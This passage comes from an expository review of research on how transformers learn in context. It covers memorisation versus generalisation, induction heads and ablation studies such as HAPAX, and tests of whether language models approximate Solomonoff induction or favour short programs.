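The researchers then changed how quickly the network learned each circuit. They slowed learning of the induction head by scaling down the learning signal for attention to the previous state, without changing what the network could compute, and the threshold roughly doubled. In a second experiment, they sped up memorisation by telling the MLP which chain each sequence came from, and the threshold rose about tenfold. The second result could also arise because a network that is told the chain needs a shorter program to recall its probabilities. The first result has no such alternative explanation,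 and it is the best evidence here that which strategy the network adopts depends on the speed of learning as well as the length of the rule.

Other work supports this. According to Wurgaft's group, *Differential learning kinetics govern the transition from memorization to generalization* (Nguyen and Reddy, 2024) found that memorising and generalising compete in a simplified classification task, and derived from the training dynamics how generalisation can appear and then fade. *Strategy coopetition explains the emergence and transience of in-context learning* (2025), a follow-up to the work on fading, proposes that the strategies cooperate as well as compete. If learning one strategy can help the other form, the other's appearance is even weaker evidence about which has the shorter description.

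However, competition involving induction heads can't fully explain fading. Wurgaft and colleagues saw generalisation fade on the urn problem in one-layer transformers that never formed induction heads. The general rule for that problem only requires counting colours.

### Simple rules and quickly learned rules

The two explanations are related, because one way to measure description length is by how fast a model learns. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* measures a model's description length as the area between its loss curve and its final loss, and uses this to predict which features a network will rely on. A feature that the network learns from few examples has a small area, so it counts as simple.

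In the experiments, networks classified images of handwritten digits as smaller or greater than 5. The digit's colour was an easy but unreliable clue, its shape was a harder but more reliable one, and a watermark at the edge of the image was a very good clue for any network that had memorised the set of patterns. The researchers estimated the two-part code length for each feature and calculated how many images it would take before a more complicated predictor had the shorter total.

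In one series of experiments, networks trained on few images relied on colour, while those trained on more relied on shape, which is a more general solution. In another, networks switched from relying on shape to relying on memorised watermarks, a less general solution, as the dataset grew. Adding more watermark patterns delayed this switch, as the theory predicts. Across all the variations, the predicted and observed switching points had a correlation of 0.976, although the networks switched gradually, whereas the theory predicts a sudden switch.

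These results come from image classifiers, so they do not directly concern in-context learning, but they show that measurements of each feature on its own can predict which one a network will prefer when it has several. The same theory can also account for the slowed induction head. Slowing its training does not change the rule's Kolmogorov complexity, but it makes the rule longer for that particular learner under the measure in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*. The threshold should therefore rise, which matches the observed result.

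But this makes the compression explanation less informative. If "short" means "quickly learned by this network", then the claim that training favours short rules comes close to saying that networks learn first what they learn fastest. The explanation still predicts when a slowly learned solution will replace a quickly learned one, but it no longer implies that the winning rule would be short when written as a program, or quick for a network with a different architecture to learn.

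### How much a model can hold

A network's capacity also limits how many answers it can memorise. In the calculation with 100 bits per task, a network with space for 50,000 bits could hold either 500 tasks without the rule or 400 tasks with it. To handle 10,000 tasks, it would have to use the rule for most of them, however long it trained.

Gibson and colleagues think they have found such a limit. Between 94 and roughly 7,000 chains, their networks formed an induction head first and memorised the chains later. The delay grew so steeply with the number of chains that they estimate it becomes infinite near 7,000. They got a similar figure from the share of chains that a network had memorised. They attribute the limit to what the recognition circuit can encode and retrieve. Seven thousand chains have 630,000 independent probabilities, which is a lot for a network whose vectors have 64 numbers.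 But the estimate is an extrapolation, and it is hard to distinguish a network that needs a very long time to memorise from one that never will.

On this account, the networks kept the general rule only when they lacked the capacity to store the answers or had not trained long enough to do so. The idea that extensive compression produces in-context learning therefore depends on what "extensive" means. Pushing the loss on a fixed set of tasks as low as possible favours memorising answers, while fitting a very varied collection into a much smaller model favours general rules. A larger model trained on the same data can rely more on memory and still have a lower loss, which counts as better compression if the size of the weights is ignored.

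Several experiments have varied network size while measuring in-context learning on new tasks or new labels, and their results do not agree.

| Experiment | What the researchers enlarged | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Raventós and colleagues, 4-layer model | Vector size or number of layers | More tasks needed before the network generalised |
| Raventós and colleagues, 8-layer model | Vector size | No effect on the threshold |
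| Wurgaft and colleagues | Width of the MLPs | More memorising |
| Singh and colleagues | Number of layers | No consistent effect |
| Singh and colleagues | Vector size | In-context learning peaked higher and faded more slowly |

Limited room would lead us to expect the results in the first and third rows. In the third row, Wurgaft and colleagues found that β, which sets how heavily complexity counts, fell exponentially as the MLPs became wider. Their estimates of description length do not depend on the network, so the formula can describe this effect but does not explain it.

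The last row shows the opposite result. Singh and colleagues suggest that copying and recall compete for space in the residual stream, and that wider vectors have room for both. Consistent with this, wider vectors did not reliably help networks trained on data that could be solved only by copying. Wider MLPs would add storage without adding shared space. This could explain why the third and last rows differ, but not why the first and last do, since larger vectors also led to more memorising in the first row. The tasks and measurements differ too much to say which result is more typical. Lepage and colleagues also found that larger networks were better at estimating new Markov chains from context.

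None of these networks was a language model trained on text. Raventós and colleagues point out that nobody has a clear way to divide a text collection into tasks and measure their diversity. Language-model training also keeps adding new kinds of document, so the number of tasks usually grows with the amount of training.

With the made-up numbers, once a network has the rule, storing one more task takes 100 bits and saves 0.01 bits per token, so it saves bits overall only if that task accounts for more than 10,000 tokens of the training data. This suggests that a learner would store the common tasks and use the rule for the rest, however large the collection became. Chan and colleagues found something similar when a few of their characters were common and most were rare. Singh and colleagues suggest that the many rare items in language may be why nobody had reported in-context learning fading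 in a large language model. They warn that it could still happen when developers train small models for very long on the same data.

Testing this would require training language models of several sizes on datasets that differ in variety but not in length, and checking at intervals whether each model can still learn something new from its prompt. Aoyama and colleagues came closest in one respect, finding that model size made no significant difference to when induction heads appeared. But that timing does not show how much a model later relies on the heads when it has the capacity to memorise the answers.

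## How much in-context learning induction heads explain

An induction head can form early in training and still contribute little to how the finished model uses its prompt. The hypothesis's fourth claim, that these heads produce most in-context learning, therefore needs separate evidence. In 2022, *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* proposed a fairly broad version of this claim. It suggested that large models contain circuits that work like the two-head circuit but can also match tokens that are similar rather than identical, and continue the pattern with a similar token.

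### Six lines of evidence from 2022

Olsson and colleagues studied 34 transformers over the course of training and ran more than 50,000 tests in which they disabled an attention head. They organised the evidence into six arguments:

1. Induction heads form at the same time as in-context learning suddenly improves.
2. Changing the architecture so that the heads form earlier also makes the improvement come earlier.
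3. Disabling the heads in small trained models greatly reduces in-context learning.
4. Some heads that copy random tokens also seem to carry out more abstract kinds of in-context learning.
5. The way the heads work in small models suggests how they could be adapted to more general tasks.
6. Many measurements change smoothly from small to large models, so the mechanism is probably the same in both.

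In-context learning improved suddenly between about 2.5 and 5 billion tokens of training. Before then, the in-context learning score (the drop in loss from the 50th to the 500th token) was below 0.15 nats, and afterwards it stayed at about 0.4. The loss curve had a bump in the same period, where the loss briefly fell faster than it had just before. One-layer models showed neither change.

To see what the models had learned, the researchers compared the models' predictions on the opening of *Harry Potter* before and after the bump, and found the changes that an induction head would cause. The models became much better at completing "The Dursleys" once the name had appeared. They became worse at predicting the first "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed "Mrs" both times before.

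More than 75% of the final score appeared during this period, but Olsson and colleagues warned against crediting all of it to induction heads. The models may have learned then to use the output of one layer in the next, which induction heads and many other mechanisms require. The score stayed at 0.4 nats while predictions at the 50th token kept improving. Staying 0.4 nats ahead of a better prediction is probably harder, so other mechanisms may have contributed more later in training.

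The change to the architecture addressed the worry about coincidence. In the modified models, each attention head mixed the key at every position with the key just before it:

new key at j = s × key at j + (1 − s) × key at j − 1

Each head learned its own s, between 0 and 1, which let it match on the previous token without help from an earlier layer. One-layer models now showed the sudden improvement, and deeper models showed it earlier than usual. This is better evidence than the timing alone, although giving every head easier access to the previous token could also have helped other mechanisms. The researchers concluded that induction heads are the minimal mechanism for the improvement, and that large models may also use others.

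Olsson and colleagues graded their evidence separately for whether induction heads account for some in-context learning and whether they account for most of it. The strongest evidence came from ablations in small attention-only models, where the effect held from the start of the sudden improvement in in-context learning to the end of training.

| Claim | Small models, attention only | Small models with MLPs | Large models |
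|---|---|---|---|
| Heads produce some in-context learning | Strong, causal | Strong, causal | Medium, correlational and mechanistic |
| Heads produce most of it | Strong, causal | Medium, causal | Medium, correlational |

### Why the two measures disagree

All of these grades concern the score, which counts every token equally. Much of ordinary text repeats itself, so copying can raise the score a great deal. *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying* (Şahin, Feucht and colleagues, 2025) found that 31.7% of tokens in the Pile, a large public text collection, complete a pair of tokens that has already occurred in the same context. Suppose a third of the tokens at position 500 can be copied in this way and almost none at position 50. If copying lowers the loss by 1.2 nats each time, the score is 0.4 nats even if the model learns nothing else from its context.

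Few-shot prompts often require an answer that does not appear in the prompt. After "Greece: Athens, China: Beijing, Egypt:", the right answer is "Cairo", but a literal induction head finds the earlier colons and raises the probability of the words that followed them, "Athens" and "Beijing". Researchers call such tasks abstractive. They call a task extractive if its answer does appear in the prompt, as when the model must pick the fruit from a list of words.

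Şahin and colleagues cite Yin and Steinhardt's *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (2025) for direct evidence that, in trained models, the score does not correlate well with accuracy on few-shot tasks. Induction heads strongly influenced the score in these models, so a researcher who measures it can find that they explain most in-context learning, while one who measures few-shot accuracy finds that they explain much less.

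### Ablations in trained language models

The effect of removing induction heads from a language model also depends on the task. *Induction Signatures Are Not Enough* (Sabry and Belz, 2025) summarises an ablation study by Crosbie and Shutova. Removing the small fraction of heads with the highest induction scores reduced the benefit of examples by up to about 32% on abstract pattern tasks, and also reduced it on ordinary language tasks. This is causal evidence that induction heads contribute to few-shot learning, and the 2022 work lacked such evidence for its large models. But a loss of up to 32% does not show that these heads produce most of the benefit.

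Yin and Steinhardt compared induction heads with function-vector heads, whose output represents the task, such as "give the capital". To find function-vector heads, researchers record a head's output on prompts with good examples, insert it while the model reads another prompt, and check whether the right answer becomes more likely. The task vector that Gibson and colleagues moved between Markov-chain sequences worked in a similar way.

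According to Şahin and colleagues, removing function-vector heads damaged few-shot learning more than removing induction heads did. This makes sense for the capitals example, where the model has to work out the relation from the examples and then apply it to Egypt. An induction head can retrieve an answer from earlier in the prompt, but not a fact that is stored only in the weights.

Yin and Steinhardt also saw that some heads with high induction scores early in training later became function-vector heads. Learning to copy could therefore help a model develop few-shot learning, even though the finished model no longer depends on copying. Testing this requires changing what the model learns during training, because the heads have already changed by the time a finished model is ablated.

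### Training without a reward for copying

Şahin and colleagues' method, HAPAX, leaves a token out of the training loss if it and the token before it have already appeared as a pair in the same context. The model still receives that token as input. In "lamp river coin lamp river", the second "river" is left out of the loss. The second "lamp" still counts because it follows "coin", which has not appeared earlier, so an induction head has nothing to match.

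The ordinary model and the HAPAX model each had 1 billion parameters and were trained on 41.7 billion tokens. A stricter version, Thresholded-HAPAX, also ignored tokens that completed a pair similar to an earlier one, such as "National" with and without a space in front. This removed 52.5% of the tokens from the loss.

HAPAX greatly weakened copying. In the ordinary model, 12 of the 128 attention heads at some point scored above 80% on the standard test of attention to the right token in repeated random strings, compared with only one in the HAPAX model. By the end of training, the HAPAX model's accuracy at repeating 25 random tokens was 66% lower than the ordinary model's, and 89% lower with the stricter version of HAPAX.

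To check that this was not just due to having fewer tokens to learn from, the researchers trained another model with the same number of tokens ignored at random. After 5,000 steps, that model repeated random strings with 93.5% accuracy, compared with 93.7% for the ordinary model and 13.3% for HAPAX.

The researchers then tested the models on 34 abstractive tasks, with five examples in each prompt. The table gives average accuracy in per cent.

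| Tasks | Ordinary | HAPAX | Thresholded-HAPAX |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 34 | 20.6 | 19.5 | 10.9 |
| All 34, with the right answer never among the examples | 15.1 | 22.1 | 12.8 |
| Word forms and meanings (4 tasks) | 30.3 | 39.8 | 18.3 |
| Translating single words into English (8 tasks) | 4.3 | 6.1 | 7.9 |
| Judging whole passages (3 tasks) | 39.2 | 9.4 | 0.4 |

On the full set of tasks, the HAPAX model did almost as well as the ordinary one despite copying much less. It did better at giving the past tense of a verb (78.2% compared with 55.3%) and at naming capitals (42.3% compared with 29.6%). More examples helped on most tasks, so the models were not just giving the answers they would have given without them.

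Extractive tasks gave the opposite result. The ordinary model was right 94.9% of the time when the task was to pick the first of three words, and the HAPAX model was right 19.1% of the time. The ordinary model did better on all but one of the extractive tasks where the two models differed significantly. Copying therefore seems to matter a great deal for few-shot tasks whose answer is in the prompt.

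### What HAPAX teaches instead

I think the apparent improvement in few-shot learning under HAPAX, in the second row of the table, is partly an effect of the training method. HAPAX removes the reward for copying, but it also rewards the model for avoiding copies. Once "river" has followed "lamp", the loss excludes every later case in which it does so again and counts only those in which something else follows "lamp". The model therefore does best by lowering the probability of "river" after "lamp".

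The researchers removed the right answer from the examples, which made it an advantage to avoid copying. The model seems to have learned to do this. Of the ten heads that attended most strongly to the token an induction head would copy, six lowered that token's probability, compared with two in the ordinary model.

The effect is clearest when a task has few possible answers. If reviews can only be positive or negative, removing the right answer from the examples leaves all five with the same label. It is then reasonable to guess that the sixth review has that label too, but this guess is wrong. On the sentiment task, the ordinary model's accuracy fell from 64.6% to 2.7%. The HAPAX model's accuracy rose from 17.4% to 36.8%, even though the prompts now contained less information about the possible labels.

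This problem affects the word-form and translation tasks less because their answers rarely repeat, so removing the repeated answers hardly changed the results. The HAPAX model's tendency to avoid copying may still explain some of its lead on these tasks, since it would make the model less likely to repeat an earlier answer by mistake, but it cannot explain how the model produces the right past tense.

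### When few-shot learning appears

HAPAX also tests whether induction heads have to form suddenly before other kinds of in-context learning can develop. Şahin and colleagues trained two further pairs of models from different random seeds. In the ordinary models, the in-context learning score peaked at 0.45 nats after 1,600 steps of about 2.1 million tokens each. This is 3.4 billion tokens, within the period Olsson's group had identified. But accuracy on abstractive tasks, where the right answer doesn't appear in the examples, stayed below 3% until step 3,000, or about 6.3 billion tokens.

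The HAPAX models' score never rose suddenly. It stayed near zero for the first 1,800 steps and then became negative, so their predictions were worse at token 500 than at token 50. Yet their accuracy on abstractive tasks began to rise at about the same time as in the ordinary models. The timing was also similar in the main pair of models.

When the researchers calculated the score only at positions that exact copying could not predict, the sudden rise disappeared from the ordinary model too, and its score there was statistically indistinguishable from the HAPAX model's. This is good evidence that the rise mostly reflects copying. It also makes the stepping-stone idea less likely, at least in the form that requires strong induction heads to appear suddenly.

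A weaker form of the idea remains possible, because HAPAX reduced copying without eliminating it. Thresholded-HAPAX reduced it further, and average accuracy on the abstractive tasks fell to about half that of the ordinary model. This could mean that copying helps, or that the model lost too much other training signal when the researchers ignored more than half the tokens. Thresholded-HAPAX did best of the three models at translation, which fits better with lost training signal than with a general need for copying.

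Previous-token heads, which are part of the induction circuit, may develop even when training doesn't reward copying, because they can also help a model in other ways, for example by joining pieces of a word together. Removing just the two strongest previous-token heads brought the ordinary model's accuracy close to zero but did less damage to the HAPAX models, which suggests that those models spread the work over more components.

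Şahin and colleagues took a partly trained model and inserted the output of an early layer, which contained a previous-token head, into a network with random weights. The highest score for attention to the right token rose from 0.076 to 0.122. The heads that responded most were among those that became the strongest induction heads during ordinary training. The effect is small, but it suggests that some heads have a slight tendency to match tokens before training rewards it, so induction heads could arise almost by accident once a previous-token head exists.

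Two failed attempts to suppress copying are better evidence for the compression hypothesis. In one, the researchers directly penalised an induction head's attention pattern, but the models still learned to copy by reading the information from a neighbouring position. In the other, they reset the weights of any head that began to act as an induction head, and the network ended up with about three times as many such heads as usual. When copying lowers the loss, training apparently produces it even if the usual mechanism is blocked.

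A larger pair of models, with 2.8 billion parameters, gave similar results on the abstractive tasks, with accuracy of 25.2% for HAPAX and 23.0% for the ordinary model. Both models are small by current standards, and their accuracy was low on many tasks. The results show that some abstractive few-shot learning can develop with weak copying, but a much larger model could rely on copying for tasks that these models cannot do.

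### Adding practice at copying

If more copying made models better at few-shot learning in general, extra practice at copying should help them. Sabry and Belz tested this on models with 0.13, 0.5 and 1 billion parameters. They added strings of random tokens to ordinary training text. Each string had 20 tokens, a space and the same 20 tokens again. A backward version reversed the second copy, and a mixed version used both orders. They started by inserting a string before half of the text samples and lowered this share steadily to zero by the end of training.

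All models of a given size received the same number of training updates, so they used equal computing power in training. The inserted strings therefore replaced some natural text.

The practice made little difference on 14 standard benchmarks. At 1 billion parameters, the best of the three versions scored 24.3 and the model trained only on natural text scored 24.2. On 19 simpler few-shot tasks, such as capitalising a word or choosing one from a list, the versions performed similarly at the two smaller sizes, but the natural-text model was clearly best at 1 billion parameters.

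It is less clear whether the method produced more induction heads, although Sabry and Belz say that it reliably increased their activity. In the smaller models, the heads appeared in earlier layers and were slightly more numerous. At 1 billion parameters, however, 12 heads had a positive copying score in the natural-text model, compared with only 6 in the best version with inserted strings. The method may have failed to improve few-shot learning at that size partly because it didn't strengthen the heads.

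Next, they tested how much the models depended on these heads. They removed the 2% of heads with the highest induction scores in each layer, which is one head per layer in models this small, and compared this with removing the same number at random. The table shows the percentage change in the score on the 19 simpler tasks, with the result for random heads in brackets.

| Training text | 0.13 billion parameters | 0.5 billion | 1 billion |
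|---|---|---|---|
| Natural text only | −22.6 (+17.0) | −14.6 (−4.2) | −19.5 (−4.0) |
| With forward copying | −4.9 (+7.3) | −10.3 (+3.8) | −14.5 (−2.6) |
| With backward copying | −5.3 (+5.3) | −8.3 (−1.2) | −12.9 (+0.7) |
| With both | −19.2 (0.0) | −12.5 (0.0) | −8.7 (−4.0) |

Removing induction heads always harmed performance more than removing random heads, and the harm was greatest in the models trained on natural text. Sabry and Belz conclude that these models formed fewer induction heads and depended more on each one, while practice at copying produced spare heads that could take over. That is possible, but the models with inserted strings may also have relied less on copying altogether, and removing one head per layer cannot distinguish these explanations. The smallest natural-text model also improved by 17% when it lost random heads, so the differences at that size are hard to interpret.

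Even the natural-text model with 1 billion parameters kept about four fifths of its score after induction heads were removed. The test probably removed too few of them to show their total contribution. On the other hand, the answer to several of the 19 tasks is a word from the prompt, which should favour induction heads.

The inserted strings also made the models worse at predicting natural text. At 1 billion parameters, perplexity was 14.9 with all three versions and 14.1 with natural text alone. Some of the weaker few-shot results may come from the models having seen less natural text.

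The results on backward strings are hard to explain by rule length alone. Two heads could copy backwards using a rule about as short as the one for forward copying. A previous-token head would mark each token with the one before it, and a later head would find the earlier copy of the current token and output its mark. Yet no head in any model scored above about 0.04 for backward copying, even after training on the reversed strings. The architecture or the optimiser may favour the forward rule, but a score for single heads could also miss a circuit that copies backwards in some other way.

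### From tokens to concepts and symbols

A defender of the original claim could reply that these experiments suppress or encourage only the copying of exact tokens, and that induction might work on more abstract units. The 2022 proposal about similar tokens already allowed for this, and researchers have since described induction heads for whole words, relations between words, and abstract variables.

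Whole words are a good test because a model can translate a French sentence in its prompt by copying the concept of each word and expressing it in English. According to Şahin and colleagues, Feucht's group found that models have separate circuits for copying concepts, which matter more for translation than the circuits that copy tokens. This supports the idea that induction can be abstract, but it counts against the fourth argument from 2022, that the same heads that copy random tokens also do the more abstract work.

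The HAPAX model also developed these concept heads, with scores similar to those in the ordinary model, so they do not seem to need strong token copying to form. The model developed function-vector heads too, and removing them harmed abstractive tasks more than removing the heads that best matched repeated tokens.

The most detailed account for abstract variables is Wessel's *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Compositional Circuit*, which describes a circuit with three stages, called abstraction, induction and retrieval. Suppose a prompt contains the patterns "cup tree cup" and "lake sand lake", followed by "door moon". The abstraction stage represents the words by their roles, so each pattern becomes "first, second, first". The induction stage predicts the next role, and the retrieval stage finds the word that fills it, which is "door". An ordinary induction head would fail because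 "moon" has not appeared earlier in the prompt.

Wessel traced this circuit in three families of language models and found it active even when the prompt had too few examples for the models to answer accurately. A single head's contribution grew by up to eight times as the number of examples rose from one to ten. Transplanting activations from prompts with a different number of examples raised accuracy from 1% to 56% on prompts with no examples, and from 17% to 88% on prompts with one.

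Transplants from the induction stage worked even between prompts that shared no tokens. This is good evidence for an abstract form of induction, because a circuit that matched particular tokens would have nothing useful to transfer. The result also bears on the dispute about whether models learn new tasks from a prompt or locate abilities they already have. For these rules at least, the circuit is already in the weights, and the examples mostly seem to activate it.

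In the same experiments, inserting a function vector into a prompt without examples raised accuracy to as much as 86%. The vector largely replaced the induction stage, but worked only if the retrieval stage was intact. Perhaps the induction stage normally identifies the task from the examples, and a function vector supplies the same information directly. If so, the finding that function-vector heads matter more would not rule out induction as the way the model identifies the task.

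This reply keeps the idea that models match a pattern and continue it, but gives up the more precise claim that heads which copy random tokens produce most in-context learning. It also gives up the narrow definition that made the original claim testable.

Researchers can still test the abstract version if they specify in advance which heads do the matching, what units those heads match, and which tasks should fail without them. Wessel comes close, since transfer between prompts with no shared tokens could easily have failed. But applying a rule to arbitrary tokens is a different task from naming a country's capital, and success at one does not show that the same circuit handles the other.

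Abstract induction is also harder to describe as a short program. The rule "find the same token and copy what followed" requires almost no knowledge about the tokens, whereas matching by concept requires the model to know which words express that concept, and the weights have to store this knowledge. The matching rule may be just as short for concepts as for tokens, but it no longer accounts for most of the information the model needs to answer.

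## Tests of whether models favour short programs

The copying rule of an induction head is one example of a short program. A broader form of the compression hypothesis is that language models favour short programs in general. To test this, researchers need an ideal predictor to compare models with. They usually choose Solomonoff induction, which Ray Solomonoff published in 1964.

### Weighting every program by its length

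Solomonoff induction considers every program that could have produced the data so far. A program of ℓ bits gets the weight 2^(−ℓ), which is the chance of writing it by tossing a coin for each bit. If M(x) is the total weight of all programs whose output begins with x, the prediction is

p(next symbol is a | x) = M(xa) / M(x)

Suppose the data are 01010101, and only two programs reproduce them. One takes 10 bits and prints 01 forever. The other takes 16 bits and prints 01 four times, then 1 forever. Their weights are 1/1,024 and 1/65,536, so the short program has 64 times the weight of the long one, and the mixture gives 0 a probability of 64/65, or 98.5%. If the next symbol is 1, encoding it takes about 6 bits, the difference between the two lengths. That symbol rules out the short program, so the mixture's later predictions come from the long one alone.

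The same accounting limits the number of mistakes. Suppose the shortest program for an endless binary sequence has N bits. Whenever the mixture favours the wrong symbol, programs with at least half of the remaining weight drop out. The right program always keeps its weight of 2^(−N), so the mixture can make at most N mistakes. For sources that involve chance, Grau-Moya, Genewein and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Universal Predictors*, give Solomonoff's bound as

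total expected squared error ≤ K(source) × ln 2

where K is the Kolmogorov complexity.

No computer can calculate these predictions exactly. There are infinitely many programs, and some run forever without printing another symbol. No general method can identify these in advance, because such a method would solve the halting problem, which Alan Turing proved unsolvable. If a computer runs more programs for longer, its estimate of M(x) will rise towards the true value, but it can't calculate how large the remaining error is.

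Any computable approximation also loses the universal guarantee. For any predictor that a computer can run, someone can write a second program that runs the predictor and always prints the symbol it considers less likely, so the predictor is wrong at every step. *Solomonoff induction* (2026), a critical book chapter, traces a conflict of this kind to the philosopher Hilary Putnam. According to *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* (2026), Sterkenburg concluded in 2018 that no computable approximation can have any of the ideal's optimality properties. To make a large neural network fail in this way, however, the second program would have to contain all of the network's weights. The network could still come close to the ideal on much simpler data.

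A network can come close to the ideal mixture on average and still predict some sources badly. Suppose an opening string has a probability of one in a million under the mixture. If the network guessed at random for the 10,000 symbols after that opening and matched the ideal everywhere else, its average loss would rise by at most 0.01 bits per sequence. But on a source that always starts with that opening, its loss could be nearly 10,000 bits higher than the ideal.

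Li and Teng (2026), in *Approximate Solomonoff Induction*, use this construction to prove that the extra error on a single source can be as large as a constant times η/w, where η is the network's average excess loss and w is the weight of the source. Averaged over all sources, the extra error is at most about 0.7η. Every extra bit in a source's program halves w, so the guarantee is weakest for sources with long programs, and a low average loss does not show that a network treats them as the ideal would. Li and Teng used AI tools to develop and draft their proofs, which they then checked and revised.

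### Training on the output of random programs

Sampling from the ideal mixture is much easier than calculating its predictions, because it only requires generating random programs and running them. Grau-Moya and colleagues at Google DeepMind did this in a programming language with seven instructions, stopping each program after 1,000 steps or 256 symbols. They then trained recurrent networks and transformers to predict the outputs. With unlimited data and capacity, such a network would converge on Solomonoff induction restricted to programs that fit these limits.

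Larger networks generally predicted better, and the outputs of longer programs were harder to predict. Every network's loss was below an upper limit on the ideal predictor's loss. The researchers calculated this limit by removing some redundant instructions from the program behind each output and converting the rest to bits. The ideal predictor never needs more bits than that, but it may need far fewer, since a shorter program could print the same output. The result therefore shows that the networks learned a lot, but not how close they came to the ideal.

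The researchers also tested the networks on two other kinds of data. The first came from variable-order Markov sources, for which context-tree weighting gives the best possible predictions. The second came from 15 tasks, such as arithmetic and reversing strings, at several levels of the Chomsky hierarchy, which ranks problems by the memory they require.

Networks trained only on random programs did better than uniform guessing on both the Markov sources and the 15 tasks. LSTMs transferred best to the Markov sources. Transformers did best on the 15 tasks, but their accuracy there rose only slightly. This is some evidence that networks can learn reusable patterns from random programs, but it is weak evidence of universal prediction because uniform guessing is a very low standard.

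When trained directly on the Markov sources, the largest transformer matched context-tree weighting on sequences of the training length. On sequences four times as long, transformers failed, while LSTMs did much better. A program that computes the right predictions would work at any length. The failure may come from how these transformers represent position, but it shows that a network can reach near-optimal loss at one length without learning the general procedure.

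The experiment does not establish that training itself prefers short programs, because short programs were common in the data and any good predictor would have learned to favour their outputs. Hahn and Goyal's grammar had the same effect by generating short trees more often.

### Language models on the same data

Language models offer a different test because their developers did not train them on random programs. In 2025, a researcher spent a week testing how well GPT-2 models of several sizes could predict the outputs of such programs, in an attempt to refute the claim that in-context learning approximates Solomonoff induction.

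The researcher used DeepMind's generator to produce 10,000 binary sequences, gave them to the models as zeros and ones separated by commas, and restricted the models' predictions to 0 and 1. For comparison, the researcher also trained a transformer on the outputs of random programs and used simple statistical models that predict the next symbol from the last few.

The specialised transformer had the lowest total loss, by a small margin. Every GPT-2 model easily beat the statistical models. Larger GPT-2 models were not consistently better than smaller ones, though they seemed to have a slight advantage on long sequences. The researcher suggests that larger models may be more strongly biased towards text and adapt more slowly to the new kind of data.

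GPT-2 passed a test that it could have failed, but copying is a simpler explanation for the result than a general preference for short programs. Random programs that print long outputs usually use a loop, so many of their outputs are probably repetitive. A model that copies from earlier in the sequence would predict these outputs well and beat any method that looks only at the last few symbols. Distinguishing the two explanations would require sequences that short programs can produce but that contain little repetition.

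The researcher also acknowledged that the work was rushed. The specialised transformer was trained for only 52,000 steps, compared with 500,000 in the original study, so its small lead may understate what such training can achieve. Most sequences were short, so the averages at later positions were less informative. The researcher left open whether language models approximate Solomonoff induction or do something else that happens to work.

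### Asking for the program itself

In *The Kolmogorov Test* (Yoran, Zheng and colleagues, 2025), a model receives a sequence of bytes and must write the shortest Python program that prints it. Some sequences were 128 bytes of real data from speech recordings, human DNA and Wikipedia. The researchers generated others with a small programming language whose functions repeat, reverse, filter and merge lists of numbers.

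The tests covered general models from 2024 and two specialised models trained for the study on a million artificial sequences, each paired with a program. The table gives the percentage of sequences that each model's programs reproduced exactly. The last column gives the size of the correct programs for artificial sequences divided by the size of the same sequences after gzip compression, so a value below 1 means the programs were smaller.

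| Model | Speech, 8-bit | DNA | Text | Artificial | Program size relative to gzip |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion parameters | 3.9 | 3.7 | 1.4 | 8.5 | 2.48 |
| Llama 3.1, 70 billion | 10.1 | 22.5 | 9.6 | 18.0 | 2.78 |
| Llama 3.1, 405 billion | 15.0 | 24.8 | 6.5 | 33.3 | 2.18 |
| GPT-4o | 36.4 | 50.3 | 54.2 | 44.7 | 1.65 |
| Specialised, 1.5 billion | below 0.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 84.5 | 0.57 |
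| Specialised, 8 billion | 0.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 92.5 | 0.56 |

GPT-4o's 54.2% on text is weak evidence of compression, because a program counts as correct even if it simply contains the whole sequence. Yoran and colleagues read 25 correct programs for each kind of data from GPT-4o and from the largest Llama model. More than 95% of the programs for real data repeated the input in some form, compared with about 20% of those for artificial data. The models therefore found patterns in some of the artificial sequences but rarely compressed the real ones.

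The specialised models compressed the artificial data better than gzip or a language model used with arithmetic coding, but this ability hardly carried over to real sequences of this length. The specialised models also wrote programs in a language designed for the artificial sequences, and the researchers measured the length of those programs with a code matched to that language. The general models wrote in Python, and the researchers measured their programs with gzip. Some of the difference in the last column comes from these choices of language and code.

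All the general models date from 2024, so the scores do not describe current models. A model could also score higher by getting better at writing and testing code, without getting better at predicting the next token.

### Predicting without writing the program

The Kolmogorov Test gives a program no credit unless it reproduces every symbol of the sequence. Many errors came from using an operation wrongly, for example by repeating a character the wrong number of times. A predictor that gave the repeated character high probability, but couldn't predict exactly when the repetition would stop, might lose only a few bits.

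If a coin lands heads 90% of the time, a good predictor can be used to encode its tosses in about 0.47 bits each on average, or about 470 bits for 1,000 tosses. A program that prints 1,000 particular tosses can be nearly that short, but only if it contains a decoder and about 470 bits that specify where the tails fall. A language model could predict such tosses well without being able to write that program.

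Conversely, Finzi and colleagues' language models could not learn to predict the output of the cellular automaton rule 30, although a model that recognises the rule could write it down in a few lines of code. A written program can run for as many steps as it needs, while a transformer has a fixed number of layers for each token.

Neither failure on the Kolmogorov Test nor good compression shows whether a model favours short programs when it predicts. *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* (2026) points out that a compressor can prefer statistically simple strings without approximating Kolmogorov complexity. For example, a short program can generate the digits of π, but gzip compresses them only about as much as it would random digits.

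### Deep learning as a search for programs

Some researchers think these tests look for programs in the wrong place. They think deep learning works because training itself is an efficient form of program synthesis, a search for programs that fit the data. They use "program" to mean a solution built from simple parts that each depend on only a few inputs. It need not resemble Python or appear in the model's output.

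Their direct evidence comes from networks that researchers have reverse-engineered. Besides the clock-addition network, they point to InceptionV1, an image classifier. Its car detector combines simpler detectors for wheels, windows and car bodies, which depend on detectors for edges and curves. The network uses the same edge detectors to recognise many other things.

Three further arguments are less direct. The first is that approximating an arbitrary smooth function of a million pixels would take an impossibly large network, so the functions that networks learn in practice must have some special structure. Deep networks can represent some functions, many of them built up step by step, with exponentially fewer parameters than shallow networks can. This suggests that the special structure is compositional, though many of the known examples are artificial.

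The second argument is that the same image classifier can memorise random labels perfectly, yet generalises well when trained on real ones. Proponents say this is because only the real labels have a short program for training to find. The third argument is that networks with different architectures often develop similar internal representations, as one would expect if they found similar programs.

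All of this is consistent with a preference for short programs, but also with the weaker claim that networks learn compositional solutions when the data have compositional structure. A network could build a car detector out of reusable parts because gradient descent finds such parts easily, even if a shorter program existed.

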